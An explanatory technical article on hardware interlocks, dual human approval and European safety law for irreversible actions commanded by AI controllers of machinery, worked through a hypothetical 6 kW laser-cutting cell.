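# Dual approval and hardware interlocks for irreversible actions by AI-controlled machinery

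## What a hardware interlock is and why AI control makes it matter

A hardware interlock is a device or circuit that keeps a hazardous function of a machine from running unless stated conditions hold. In a microwave oven, for example, opening the door breaks the circuit that powers the microwave source, even if time remains on the timer. Factories use interlocks on presses, furnaces and robot cells, and physicists use them on particle accelerators. *Safety of machinery* (ISO 14119, 2024) defines an interlock as a device that prevents hazardous machine functions under specified conditions, "generally as long as a guard is not closed". The standard's rules cover devices on guards, meaning doors, covers and fences, but its definition does not limit the condition to guards, so the condition can also be a person's consent.

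Consent matters most for actions that nobody can undo, such as a cut, a weld, a demolition stroke, a detonation or the discharge of a capacitor bank. An AI controller is the system that plans the work and commands the machine, and it may be a language-model agent or a control policy learned from data. When it commands an irreversible action, an interlock can withhold the energy until a person confirms the action by a deliberate physical act. Dual approval is the rule that two independent consents must both be present before an action runs.

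### From the plan to the beam

In this hypothetical example, a robot arm inside a fenced cell carries the head of a 6 kW laser cutter for sheet metal. An AI controller on an ordinary computer receives a drawing of the part and a camera image of the sheet, then plans the head's path, speed, and laser power for each cut. One operator works outside the fence, next to the cell's only door. Such a cell is plausible because laboratories and manufacturers already let AI agents run robot arms and lasers through the Model Hardware Standard, a shared driver specification from the AI company Anthropic.

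An AI controller outputs only text or numbers. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), for example, describes a small production line with a laser, a computer-controlled machine tool and a transport robot. A language model receives a prompt that lists the robot's functions (dock, load, unload, undock) and gives it a task, such as carrying a workpiece from the laser to the machine tool. The model answers with a series of steps. Each function has a web address, and calling that address makes the robot move.

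In the laser cell, the AI controller sends its cutting plan to a gateway program, which applies software limits by rejecting commands outside set bounds. The plan then goes to the cell's ordinary control system, an industrial computer that turns it into motor positions, a power setting and a "beam on" signal. That signal carries information but almost no energy. The beam's energy travels separately, from the mains through a power supply into the laser source.

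The interlock sits on the energy route. In its simplest form it is a contactor, a heavy relay, between the mains and the laser's power supply. Its closed contact is the hardware permission, the physical condition without which the energy cannot flow. Engineers call this a permissive. The operator gives it by pressing a button whose wires run to the contactor's circuit and not to any computer that the AI controller can reach. The logic is a plain conjunction:

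beam = command AND hardware permission

Permission alone does not start the machine. ISO says the same about guards that lock, where closing and locking the guard allows the hazardous function to operate but does not start it. A command sent without permission has no effect either, because the power supply it reaches has no power.

Engineers use "permissive" and "interlock" more loosely than this. In LibreTexts' *Permissive and Interlock Circuits*, a textbook chapter, permissives are the conditions that must all hold before equipment starts, while an interlock prevents two incompatible actions from happening at once, such as running a motor forwards and backwards. In Rockwell Automation's *Process Interlocks (PINTLK)*, a manual page for industrial controllers, an interlock can stop equipment at any time while it is running, whereas the controller ignores a permissive once the equipment has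 started. If the controller checks the operator's consent to an irreversible cut only at the start, the operator cannot withdraw it partway through, so the hardware permission has to hold for as long as the beam is on.

Rockwell's interlock is also an instruction in a control program, and it allows individual conditions to be bypassed. It may be good engineering, but it is not a barrier of the kind described above, because it runs on the same type of controller that carries out the commands. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes the separation that a hardware interlock is meant to provide. At ATLAS, one of the large detectors at the CERN particle physics laboratory, one system handles routine control, while a dedicated and redundant safety system can override it and bring equipment to a safe state by itself. *Industry Needs for ML in Safety Critical Systems*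 (Servan-Schreiber and Lacaze, 2026) applies the same principle to AI control of accelerators and nuclear facilities. In its architecture, a deterministic safety layer has sole enforcement authority, and no action proposed by the model reaches the plant without that layer's approval.

The whole chain in the laser cell, from the operator's button to the contactor, performs a safety function. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which governs machinery, defines this as a function that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. Engineers usually mean the risk of injury. Keeping the beam off is a safety function because someone inside the fence is more likely to be hurt if the contactor sticks closed. When a failure could only spoil a sheet of steel, the same circuit protects property. Sakharov describes separate systems for these purposes at CERN's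 Large Hadron Collider, where one prevents damage from the energy stored in the beams and magnets and another keeps people out of the tunnel while the accelerator is in a dangerous state.

### Why a broken wire removes permission

A contactor's coil holds its contacts closed against a spring only while current flows through the coil. Designers wire a switch for each condition in series with the coil, so any one switch can break the circuit. The furnace in the LibreTexts chapter has switches for low and high fuel pressure, air flow, damper position and access door. The high-pressure switch is closed at rest and opens when the pressure rises too far. In the laser cell, the circuit would include the door switch, the emergency stop and the operator's confirmation.

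A severed cable, a loose terminal, a blown fuse or a dead supply then has the same effect as an open door. The coil loses its current, the spring pulls the contacts apart and the beam shuts off. If the designer had instead used current to block the beam, the same severed cable would leave the laser free to fire, and nobody would find out until the block was needed.

For this reason *Fault tolerance in machine safety* (2019), a white paper from the German electrical manufacturers' association ZVEI, treats the removal of energy as a fundamental safety principle. In most cases, a power failure alone then brings the machine to a safe stop. The European Union similarly requires that if a component of an interlocked guard is missing or fails, the hazardous function stops or cannot start. The same principle applies to data links. *The FLARE Facility* (2026) describes an interlock for a research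 installation with high-voltage areas, in which the loss of communication or of a remote input/output unit switches all outputs off and raises an alarm.

The principle covers faults that interrupt the current, but not a contact that has welded shut or a stray connection that bridges the operator's button. Either of these signals approval the operator has not given, so guarding against them requires duplicate channels and monitoring.

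### Safe state and stored energy

The safe state is the condition the machine must reach when permission is absent or withdrawn. In the laser cell, the beam is off and the arm is at rest. ZVEI warns against cutting the energy where the loss would itself create a hazard, such as when a clamp loses its force and releases a tool. If electric clamps hold the sheet in the laser cell, the interlock should cut power to the laser and the motors but not to the clamps. The European Union allows circuits that hold parts to stay connected when the rest of the machine is isolated, provided the manufacturer takes special steps to protect the operator.

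Switching off the supply also does not remove the energy already stored in the machine's capacitors, pressurised hydraulics, springs, raised loads and hot material. *Protection of Hardware* (2016), on the power systems of particle accelerators, describes an interlock that trips the system when someone opens the door of a power cabinet. This removes the main hazards, but the equipment is still not approved for access. Before touching it, workers must lock out the power sources, verify that no input power remains, discharge the capacitor banks and, where necessary, fit ground clamps so that nothing can charge up again.

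The danger of stored energy depends on more than its amount. Sakharov also lists the rate of release, the volume or mass that receives the energy, and the fraction of the energy that reaches it. If *E* is the stored energy, the release rate is |d*E*/d*t*|. The 6 kW laser takes one second to deliver 6 kilojoules, while a capacitor bank that releases the same energy in a thousandth of a second delivers an average of 6 megawatts.

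A contactor between the mains and a charged capacitor bank is therefore in the wrong place, because opening it stops further charging but leaves the full discharge available. The interlock has to sit between the bank and the work, or the bank has to stay empty until someone has given permission to charge it.

### What makes an action irreversible

Some actions, such as a detonation or the discharge of a capacitor bank, do all their harm before a person can notice the error, react and stop the machine. Other actions leave time to intervene, but stopping them does not undo the damage already done. If a laser cutting head moves along the wrong line at 100 millimetres per second and the operator takes one second to notice and hit the stop button, the sheet will have a slot 100 millimetres long.

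The European Union's machinery regulation exempts a machine from carrying an emergency stop where the device would not lessen the risk, for instance because it would not shorten the stopping time. Where emergency stops are fitted, they must back up other safeguards, not replace them. The European Commission also considers reversibility when it judges how severe the potential harm from a category of machinery is, but in the regulation the term refers to injury to a person. A demolition machine that brings down the wrong wall may injure nobody and still do irreversible damage, so a broader sense that includes such damage is more useful for deciding when to ask for confirmation. In either sense, approval has to come before the machine receives the power to act.

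### Three arrangements called dual approval

In the laser cell, dual approval requires a software command from the AI controller and a hardware permission from the operator, who presses a button to let the energy through. The two approvals travel by different routes and fail for different reasons, so neither a planner bug nor a stuck button can supply both. The weak point is the operator's judgement, because the laser will still fire if the operator confirms a wrong cut.

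Dual approval can also mean approval by two people. In *Two-Person Control*, a review for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Pedersen (2017) defines two-person control as an arrangement in which no one can reach an asset alone. It can be enforced by hardware, such as a vault that needs two combinations, or by procedure. Pedersen opens with cases where it failed, including the 1983 robbery of the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow. Two guards each knew part of the vault combination, and an insider told the robbers which two. The robbers forced both to cooperate. Pedersen is concerned with theft, where the danger is a dishonest or coerced insider. In a machine shop, an honest mistake is more likely, and a second person helps only if they check the job independently.

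The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also uses "dual authorization" to mean approval by two people, in a security control reproduced on myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* page. NIST cautions that organisations should weigh the risk of waiting for two approvals when safety needs an immediate response. For machinery, this suggests that starting the beam may need two people's consent, but anyone should be able to stop it alone. European Union rules already give stop controls priority over start controls.

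Finally, people use the term for two separate acts by one person, such as turning a key and then pressing a button. This protects against a sleeve catching a switch or a hand landing on the wrong control, and it fits the European Union's requirement that a hazardous effect should follow only from a deliberate action. But nobody else checks the decision, so an operator who has misread the drawing will still perform both acts. The laser cell, with its single operator, can combine a software command with a hardware permission and require two acts for that permission, but two-person approval would need a second person at the fence.

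### What changes when the planner is an AI

Conventional laser cutters also fire on commands from software, and software alone was an inadequate safeguard long before language models. The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, whose designers had replaced hardware interlocks with software checks, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. But a conventional cutter repeats a program that somebody wrote, tested on scrap and corrected, so after a thousand identical parts the next cut is largely predictable.

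An AI controller writes a new plan for each sheet, so approval of one plan is little evidence that the next is safe. The European Union requires that machinery with self-evolving behaviour stay within its defined task and movement space. These limits are sensible, but a machine can cut along the wrong line without breaking them. The regulation also lets machines in automatic mode start without human intervention, provided this does not lead to a hazardous situation. It is much easier to show that a fixed program meets this condition than to show it for plans that have not been written yet.

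The industrial record gives some reason for caution. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 88 publications on agents built around large AI models. Three quarters of the systems were at the prototype or early validation stage, and only 9.1% of the publications offered evidence oriented towards deployment. Hallucination and unstable output were among the most common limitations. The survey reaches back to 2020, and current models are far more capable than many of those it covers. Yet *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), which covers work up to the end of August 2026, still found that AI systems' means of acting had grown more convincingly than the evidence that anyone can verify the results. Much of the testing takes place in settings that the experimenters can reset, which is impossible once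 a machine has cut a sheet of steel.

Speed adds to the difficulty. Large models are slow by the standards of machine control, and Henkel and colleagues list latency as a common complaint, but a single answer can contain hundreds of movements that the machine then executes at its own pace. Servan-Schreiber and Lacaze deliberately run the model much more slowly than the machine can react, and simulate every proposed action before presenting it. Even so, one operator at a fence cannot study every movement of every plan. If each movement needed a button press, the operator would soon press without looking, so confirmation must be reserved for the commands that warrant it.

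## Deciding which commands need hardware confirmation and how reliable it must be

The designer of the laser cell first needs a list of everything the AI controller can send. This includes movements, laser power and "beam on", as well as administrative commands that are easier to forget, such as clearing a fault, switching the operating mode or editing a limit in the gateway. A general function like "write parameter" needs particular care, because it may give access to hundreds of settings that nobody thought of as commands.

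For each command, the designer works out the worst it could do in every state of the machine: cutting with the door shut, loading with the door open, setup, maintenance, and recovery after a stop. For example, moving the head to the corner of the table is harmless while the door is shut, but it can break the arm of someone loading a sheet. The designer assumes that the command arrives at the wrong moment with the worst value the gateway will accept. At this stage, the designer ignores how often the AI controller would send such a command, because nobody has a reliable figure for that.

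European Union law similarly requires a manufacturer's risk assessment to cover reasonably foreseeable misuse and, for a machine that learns, the hazards that its intended evolution could create after sale.

### Five classes of command

A command's class depends on the worst harm it could cause. A free command can do no serious harm in any state, so it runs unchecked. A software-limited command is acceptable within bounds that the gateway can enforce, such as a maximum speed or a region of the table. Because the gateway is ordinary software, hardware must also protect people if exceeding a bound could injure them.

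Single confirmation suits an irreversible action that one informed person can judge. Combined with the AI controller's command, it counts as dual approval. Dual confirmation, in which two people confirm separately, makes sense when a mistake would cause grave loss and one person could easily miss it. Some commands should never be available to the AI controller, mainly because they weaken the safeguards.

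For the laser cell, the result might look like this:

| Command | Worst effect | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Read the camera or machine status | None | Free |
| Stop the beam and the arm | A half-finished cut spoils the sheet | Free |
| Move the head with the beam off | The arm strikes someone loading a sheet | Software-limited; the door switch also cuts motor power |
| Set laser power or cutting speed | The cut differs from the one the operator approved | Software-limited, and fixed after confirmation |
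| Turn on the nitrogen that clears molten metal from the cut | Gas displaces the air while someone is inside | Software-limited; an oxygen sensor also closes the valve |
| Release the clamps | A heavy part slides onto someone unloading it | Single confirmation |
| Beam on, stock sheet | The beam blinds or burns someone inside, or ruins the sheet | Single confirmation, once per sheet |
| Beam on, one-off structural part | The beam severs a part that nobody can replace in time | Dual confirmation |
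| Beam on with the door open, for alignment | The beam blinds or burns the technician | Never available |
| Reset a tripped interlock or change a limit | The other safeguards stop working | Never available |

Stopping needs no confirmation, even though it can ruin a sheet, because a delayed stop can do far more damage. Each confirmation for stock sheets covers a whole sheet to reduce how often the operator must confirm. If the cell processes 40 sheets in a shift and each needs 200 cuts, the operator confirms 40 times instead of 8,000.

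"Beam on" appears in three rows, so the interlock needs a signal showing what is on the table and which mode the cell is in. That signal must not come from the AI controller. If the controller's job label set the number of confirmations, one wrong label would reduce two-person approval to one. Instead, a supervisor can turn a keyed selector, or the fixture for structural parts can close its own switch. The European Union already requires a lockable mode selector, or an equivalent restriction by category of operator, on machines whose modes need different protective measures.

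The regulation also supports the last two rows. When a machine must run with a guard open, hazardous functions may operate only under reduced-risk conditions and only through controls that someone keeps actuating. A command from the AI controller cannot replace a technician actuating such a control. The regulation also forbids the machine or an operator from changing a safety function's settings or rules, including during a learning phase, where the change could lead to a hazardous situation.

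Checking commands one at a time is not enough, because a series of individually harmless commands can cause harm. For example, ten small movements, each within the gateway's limits, can carry the head from the approved part to the one beside it. The designer should therefore treat the sheet, path, speed and power as a single action, and a change to any of them should cancel the confirmation.

### The risk graph

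The classification shows where hardware must stand between a command and its effect, but not how reliable the hardware must be. For that, engineers commonly use ISO 13849-1, the international standard for the safety-related parts of machine control systems. It grades safety functions by performance level (PL), from a to e, and its risk graph gives the level required. The graph asks about the risk as it would be without the safety function:

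- **Severity:** is the likely injury slight and normally reversible (S1), or serious and normally irreversible, including death (S2)?
- **Exposure:** are people in the danger zone seldom or briefly (F1), or often or for long periods (F2)?
- **Avoidance:** could a person escape the harm under certain conditions (P1), or hardly ever (P2)?

Under the standard, exposure counts as F2 if people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes, unless there is a reason to decide otherwise. F1 is acceptable if they enter no more often than that and spend no more than a twentieth of the operating time there.

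Each performance level allows a range of average probabilities of dangerous failure per hour. If the probability is λ and the cell runs for 4,000 hours a year, the average time between dangerous failures is 1/(4,000λ) years. The last column gives this time for the highest probability each level allows.

| PL | Answers that lead to it | Dangerous failures per hour | Years between failures, at worst |
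|---|---|---|---|
| a | S1, F1, P1 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 |
| b | S1 with F1 and P2, or F2 and P1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 25 |
| c | S1, F2, P2; or S2, F1, P1 | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 83 |
| d | S2 with F1 and P2, or F2 and P1 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 250 |
| e | S2, F2, P2 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 2,500 |

To reach a performance level, a circuit must have a low enough failure rate and also meet the standard's conditions on structure and fault detection, which are part of circuit design.

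### The required level for "laser on"

The safety function keeps the beam off while anyone is inside the cell. A 6 kW beam can blind a person or burn through flesh, so the severity is S2. Cutting lasers of this kind usually emit invisible infrared light, and nobody can dodge a beam, so avoidance is P2, leaving only exposure to be rated.

Suppose first that the cell cuts large sheets, and the operator enters four times per eight-hour shift for three minutes each time. That is 12 of 480 minutes, or 2.5% of the operating time, with two hours between entries. Exposure is F1, and the graph gives PL d.

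If the same cell cuts small sheets and the operator enters every ten minutes to change them, exposure is F2 and the required level rises to PL e. The maximum permitted failure rate falls by a factor of ten, although the laser and the AI controller are the same. A workshop that builds for large sheets and later takes on small batches will therefore have an interlock below the required level. If small batches are at all likely, it is better to build for PL e from the start, or to load sheets through a hatch so that nobody has to enter.

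The standard lets designers lower the requirement by one level if they can justify a low probability of the hazardous event, here a "beam on" command while somebody is inside. That reduction is hard to defend for an AI-controlled machine, because a few months without such a command are little evidence that the controller's future plans won't include one.

The result applies directly to the door switch. The operator's button needs the same level if the layout lets someone shut the door behind a colleague, because the operator's look into the cell before confirming then helps protect that colleague. The European Union requires either that the operator can make sure from each control position that the danger zone is empty, or that the control system prevents starting while someone is in it. If neither is feasible, an audible or visual warning must give people time to leave or prevent the start.

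If a separate device reliably detects anyone inside, the button mainly prevents wrong cuts and may not need to be as reliable. The contactor serves both functions, so it has to meet the higher of the two reliability requirements. These figures don't cover the operator's judgement.

### When the loss is a thing and not a person

The European Union's machinery regulation protects property "where appropriate", but its safety requirements define risk as a combination of the probability and degree of injury or damage to health. The risk graph also considers only harm to people. Cutting through an irreplaceable part when the cell is empty and the door is locked carries almost no risk by this measure, so the graph gives no reason to require confirmation.

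A simple comparison of costs can fill the gap. Let *p* be the probability that a planned cut is wrong, *q* the share of wrong cuts that the person confirming would catch, *L* the loss that nobody can recover and *c* the cost of the pause. A confirmation is worth having if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

Suppose one plan in 500 is wrong, the operator catches half of the wrong ones, and a check takes 20 seconds at €60 an hour, or about €0.33. The check then saves an average of €0.40 on a €400 sheet, barely more than it costs, and less than a cent on an €8 sheet. On a structural part worth €200,000 it saves €200, which would justify a second person and a much longer check. The least certain figure is *q*, the share of wrong plans the operator catches, which is likely to fall as the number of confirmations rises. A workshop can estimate it by adding a few deliberately wrong plans to the queue while the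 laser is disabled.

The owner can set a reliability target in the same way. If the owner accepts an average loss of €1,000 a year from interlock failures on that €200,000 part, the circuit may fail dangerously at most 0.005 times a year. Over 4,000 hours, that is 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is within the range of PL c. The estimate is pessimistic because a failed interlock causes no loss until the AI controller sends a wrong cut that nobody has approved.

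These sums apply only if the damage is limited to the part. If the beam weakens a girder that will later hold up a floor, the girder may fail with people underneath. The severity is then S2, and the designer needs a risk assessment for those people too.

### What European law requires of the machine

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. It does not contain a list of commands that need a human decision. Its closest rule is that when a control device can perform several different actions, the machine must clearly display the action and, where necessary, ask for confirmation. This rule fits the operator's button in the laser cell well, because the button authorises a different cut each time.

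A machine may generally start only when someone deliberately operates a control provided for that purpose. The same rule applies to restarting after a stop and to significant changes in operating conditions. Automatic mode is exempt in all three cases as long as no hazardous situation results, so the law does not require the workshop to have someone confirm every sheet. Any reason to do so must come from the risk assessment or the consequences of a mistake.

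Control systems must withstand foreseeable malicious interference, and faults or logic errors must not lead to hazardous situations. Foreseeable human error must not lead to them either, which is a reason to avoid an interlock that depends on one tired operator. Manufacturers must also enable a log that records interventions and safety software versions for five years after each upload.

Someone must also be able to correct machines with self-evolving behaviour at all times. Their software-based safety systems must be able to record data on safety-related decisions, and this data must be kept for a year. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, points out a difficulty with requiring manufacturers to limit a robot's task and movement space, because the user often sets the robot's tasks and working area.

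The rules on corruption, meaning accidental or deliberate tampering with software, data or signals, apply most directly to the AI controller. Connecting another device to the machine, including a remote one, must not lead to a hazardous situation, and the computer running the AI controller is such a device. Manufacturers must identify and protect the software and data that safety depends on. The machine must show which safety software it is running and collect evidence of any intervention, legitimate or not. Wiring a button straight to the contactor circuit leaves the manufacturer much less software to protect and document.

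Industry groups asked for a delay to these rules, but draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), held in April, record that the Commission foresaw none. The supporting standard, EN 50742, was due for publication only in October 2026, three months before the rules apply. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page that tracks the Commission's official but non-binding guidance, the expert group approved a chapter on corruption and control systems on 5 November.

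Under European Union law, a workshop that builds the laser cell for its own use counts as the manufacturer, and anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on a manufacturer's duties. Adding an AI controller to an older laser can count as a substantial modification if the original maker did not foresee the change and it creates a hazard that calls for new protective devices and changes to the safety control system. Machines specially built for research and temporary use in laboratories are exempt.

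### When a notified body must assess the AI

In the European Union, manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but some categories require a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The strictest list includes safety components that rely on machine learning, show "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and are used for "ensuring safety functions". It also includes machines with such systems built in, though the requirement covers only those systems. The manufacturer can choose to have a sample design examined, its quality system approved or each unit verified, but cannot certify the AI without a notified body.

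Whether the laser cell is affected depends on the words "ensuring safety functions." An AI controller that only plans cuts does not fall into this category, however much it learns, but a neural network that keeps the beam off when it detects a person could well do so.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is less clear whether the term covers a network that is frozen after training, which is how manufacturers deploy most models. *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025), from the testing company Intertek, gives the term a broad reading that includes frozen models, because their behaviour was learned and is hard to predict whether or not the learning continues. The regulation's preamble lends this reading some support, since it justifies outside assessment by characteristics such as data dependency and opacity, which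 frozen networks also have. Intertek sells such assessments, so it has a commercial interest in the broad reading.

In the narrow reading, only systems that keep changing in use are self-evolving. The preamble excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving" that is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. The regulation also calls for manufacturers to assess the intended evolution of such behaviour over the machine's life, which makes little sense for a model that will never change. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, also distinguishes models whose behaviour is fixed during development from those that keep learning, and its test principles require that continuous learning have no dangerous impact on safety functions.

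The narrow reading is closer to the regulation's wording, but the broad one better fits its stated reasons. The exclusion in the preamble does not settle which is right, because a frozen network can no longer learn, yet nobody programmed its behaviour in the usual sense. A language-model agent is even harder to classify, because its weights may be frozen while notes it saves for itself change what it does next. The Commission has not resolved the question either. As of November 2026, IBF Solutions reported that the draft guidance on AI-supported safety functions still lacked full approval from its own editorial group. Until that changes, anyone who puts a frozen network into a safety function should budget for a notified body.

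### The 2026 amendment

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, makes the machinery regulation the main source of technical requirements for machinery with an AI-based safety function. Such machinery was due to come under both the machinery regulation and the EU's AI Act. The 2026 regulation moves machinery to a part of the AI Act where only a few provisions apply directly.

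The requirements for high-risk AI remain, but the Commission must write them into the machinery regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. These acts are to reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, human oversight and accuracy. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation by the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, notes that manufacturers should in principle not need a second conformity assessment, but that the practical effect depends on what the delegated acts contain. Meanwhile, the existing machinery requirements apply in full from January 2027, and manufacturers may use standards recognised under the AI Act to show that their high-risk AI complies.

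The amendment also rewrites the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now performs a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. The preamble excludes AI that serves only automation, convenience or performance optimisation, which seems to describe an AI that plans laser cuts. But the definition also covers any component whose failure endangers people or property, and a planner that directly controls a 6 kW beam could qualify. A hardware interlock is a good answer to the risk to people but a weaker one to the risk to property, since an operator may approve a bad cut.

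That weakness matters less than it seems because, as Mahler explains, an AI safety component in machinery counts as high-risk under the act only if the machinery rules also require a third-party assessment. They do not require one for a planner that performs no safety function.

### The position in the United States

The United States has no equivalent rule for AI in machinery. According to an article in the National Law Review, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has issued no regulations specific to AI in safety programmes. Its general rules apply, and employers cannot transfer their responsibility for complying with them to a vendor or an algorithm.

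The general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA's machine-guarding standard also requires guards on dangerous parts, and the National Law Review warns that AI vision systems can supplement these physical guards but not replace them. The employer's lockout programme for maintenance must also cover AI-driven machinery.

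An American workshop therefore gets no official answer on whether a frozen model counts as self-evolving, but it doesn't need one. After an accident, it needs to be able to show that it recognised the hazard and dealt with it. A written command classification and a risk graph with stated assumptions would help, although no AI-specific rule requires them.

### What a maker gains and gives up by keeping the AI outside the safety function

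If people's safety depends only on the door switch, the button and the contactor circuit, the maker can calculate a failure rate from the components' known reliability data. No comparable figure exists for a neural network that must recognise a person behind a sheet of steel. The maker also avoids the dispute over the term "self-evolving", and the AI creates no need for a notified body. Replacing the planner with a newer model does not change the assessed safety function, provided the new model gains no access to that function's settings and no new commands.

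Even with this separation, the rules on self-evolving control systems still apply if the planner keeps learning, including the limits on task and movement space. The safety circuit may also need outside assessment, because logic units that ensure safety functions are on a second European list. Manufacturers may assess their own products on this list only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The European Commission has said that these products may need a notified body if the standards do not cover their digital elements.

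The maker gives up any credit in the risk assessment for what the AI can perceive. A camera system might notice a technician crouching behind the table, whom a door switch would miss. The maker can still let it stop the beam, and probably should, but the assessment must show that the risk is acceptable without it. If the maker relies on the camera to justify a lower performance level, or sells it as protection for people, the AI becomes part of the safety function. The wired circuit also cuts the beam whenever the door opens, even if a person or a good vision system could see that nobody is near, and each of those stops reduces production time.

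This trade-off is worthwhile for the laser cell, because a fence and a door are an inexpensive way to separate people from the beam. It is less worthwhile for a demolition robot on an open site, where there may be no door to fit with a switch and detecting people is most of the problem.

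## Building the circuit between the command and the energy

A button wired to a single contactor stops the AI controller from firing the laser by itself, but only until that contactor's contacts weld shut. In the small-sheet version of the laser cell, the interlock has to reach PL e, which requires a second contactor and a way to detect when either one has stuck.

### Permission in series with the energy

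The mains supply passes through two contactors in series, Q1 and then Q2, before reaching the laser's power supply, so either contactor can cut the power on its own. A dedicated safety relay drives the two coils through separate outputs. If the power supply's capacitors hold a dangerous charge, the contactors belong after them.

Each sheet then goes through the same sequence:

1. The operator shuts the door and presses the confirmation button, which has two separate contacts.
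2. The safety relay checks that both button contacts changed together, that the door and emergency-stop circuits are closed, and that both contactors opened after the last sheet.
3. When the operator releases the button, the relay energises both coils and keeps them energised. The laser's power supply now has power, but there is no beam.
4. The control system's "beam on" signal starts the cut.
5. The relay releases both coils when the door opens, when someone presses the emergency stop, or when a hardware timer runs out.

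The relay acts on the release of the button because a button that is taped down or has welded contacts never produces that signal change. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) explains that the current edition of the standard requires a monitored signal change of this kind for manual reset, which re-arms a safety circuit after it has tripped. The same rule suits the confirmation button. The reset needs a separate button outside the fence, with a view of the whole cell and no connection to the AI controller. Pressing it readies the circuit for a new confirmation but does not power the laser.

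The timer limits how long the AI controller can use one confirmation. If the longest approved cut takes seven minutes, an eight-minute timer leaves a one-minute margin. No software can extend the timer.

In the truth table, 1 means that a command or confirmation is present, a circuit is closed or the beam is on.

| "Beam on" command | Operator's confirmation | Door and emergency-stop circuits | Q1 and Q2 | Beam |
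|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Software controls only the first column, and a 1 there produces a beam only if the next two columns also contain a 1. Software can still add protection if the designer puts a contact from the ordinary control system in series with the coils. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a guide from the German accident insurers' research institute, describes such a circuit. An ordinary industrial computer monitors the door switches and can release both contactors through an extra relay. Because the connection is in series, the computer can only remove permission.

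Valves do the same job in a hydraulic machine. In another of the guide's examples, a laser scanner monitors the area around a moving cylinder. One valve blocks the cylinder by returning to its centre position, and a second valve closes a non-return valve that also holds the cylinder still. The first valve moves in every work cycle, so a fault tends to show up during production. The other two close only when someone enters the area, though at least once per shift, so a sensor monitors the non-return valve's position.

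### How the circuit finds a welded contact

Switching wears a contactor's main contacts until they weld. A mirror contact is an auxiliary contact linked to the main contacts so that it cannot close while any of them is stuck shut. To detect welding, the designer wires the mirror contacts of Q1 and Q2 in series to the safety relay's feedback input.

If Q1 welds during a cut, Q2 still disconnects the laser at the end of the sheet. Q1's mirror contact stays open, so the next press of the confirmation button has no effect, and the cell stays out of production until someone replaces Q1. Without the mirror contact, the cell would keep cutting with only Q2 protecting people.

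This check works only when the contactors open. The laser cell tests them with every sheet, but in an interlock that rarely operates, a weld could go undetected for years. For relays and contactors, Hauke and colleagues report a minimum test frequency of once a month for PL e and once a year for PL d with two channels.

The inputs need monitoring too. A door can have two switches, one that opens and one that closes as the door moves, so that a broken mechanism or a short circuit makes them disagree. Connecting the switches of several doors in series weakens this check. If a contact on door A sticks, the two channels disagree and the relay locks out. When someone then opens and shuts door B, both channels open and close correctly, and the relay may clear the lockout even though the contact on door A is still faulty. Engineers call this fault masking, and an annex of ISO's interlock standard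 covers it. The laser cell can avoid the problem by giving the door, the emergency stop and the button separate inputs.

### Safe torque off for the arm

The robot arm needs its own interlock because a moving arm can crush someone even when the laser is off. Electronic drives supply the arm's motors with current by rapidly switching transistors. Many drives have a safe-torque-off input. When the signal at this input disappears, the drive blocks the switching and the motor can no longer produce torque, although the drive stays powered. Stopping the motor this way uses no main contacts that could wear out.

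Safe torque off does not brake the arm, so a vertical axis will fall unless a mechanical brake holds it. The motor cables may still carry a dangerous voltage, so anyone working on the wiring must isolate the supply first.

For a drive without this input, Hauke and colleagues combine a contactor with the drive's ordinary inhibit signal. The two methods work differently, so a single cause is less likely to disable both.

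### Five types of interlocking device

ISO sorts the devices that detect or control a guard's position into five types. An actuator is the part that moves with the guard and operates the switch. A coded actuator works only with a matching switch.

| Type | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mechanical contact, uncoded actuator | A hinge switch |
| 2 | Mechanical contact, coded actuator | A shaped tongue that enters a slot |
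| 3 | No contact, uncoded actuator | A proximity switch |
| 4 | No contact, coded actuator | A radio tag and reader |
| 5 | Transfer of a trapped key | A door lock that needs the key from the power switch |

Coding makes a switch harder to bypass with a spare part or a piece of metal. Low-level coding has up to nine variations, medium-level coding 10 to 1,000, and high-level coding more than 1,000. A Type 4 device with high-level coding would suit the laser cell's door, because metal dust can jam a mechanical slot.

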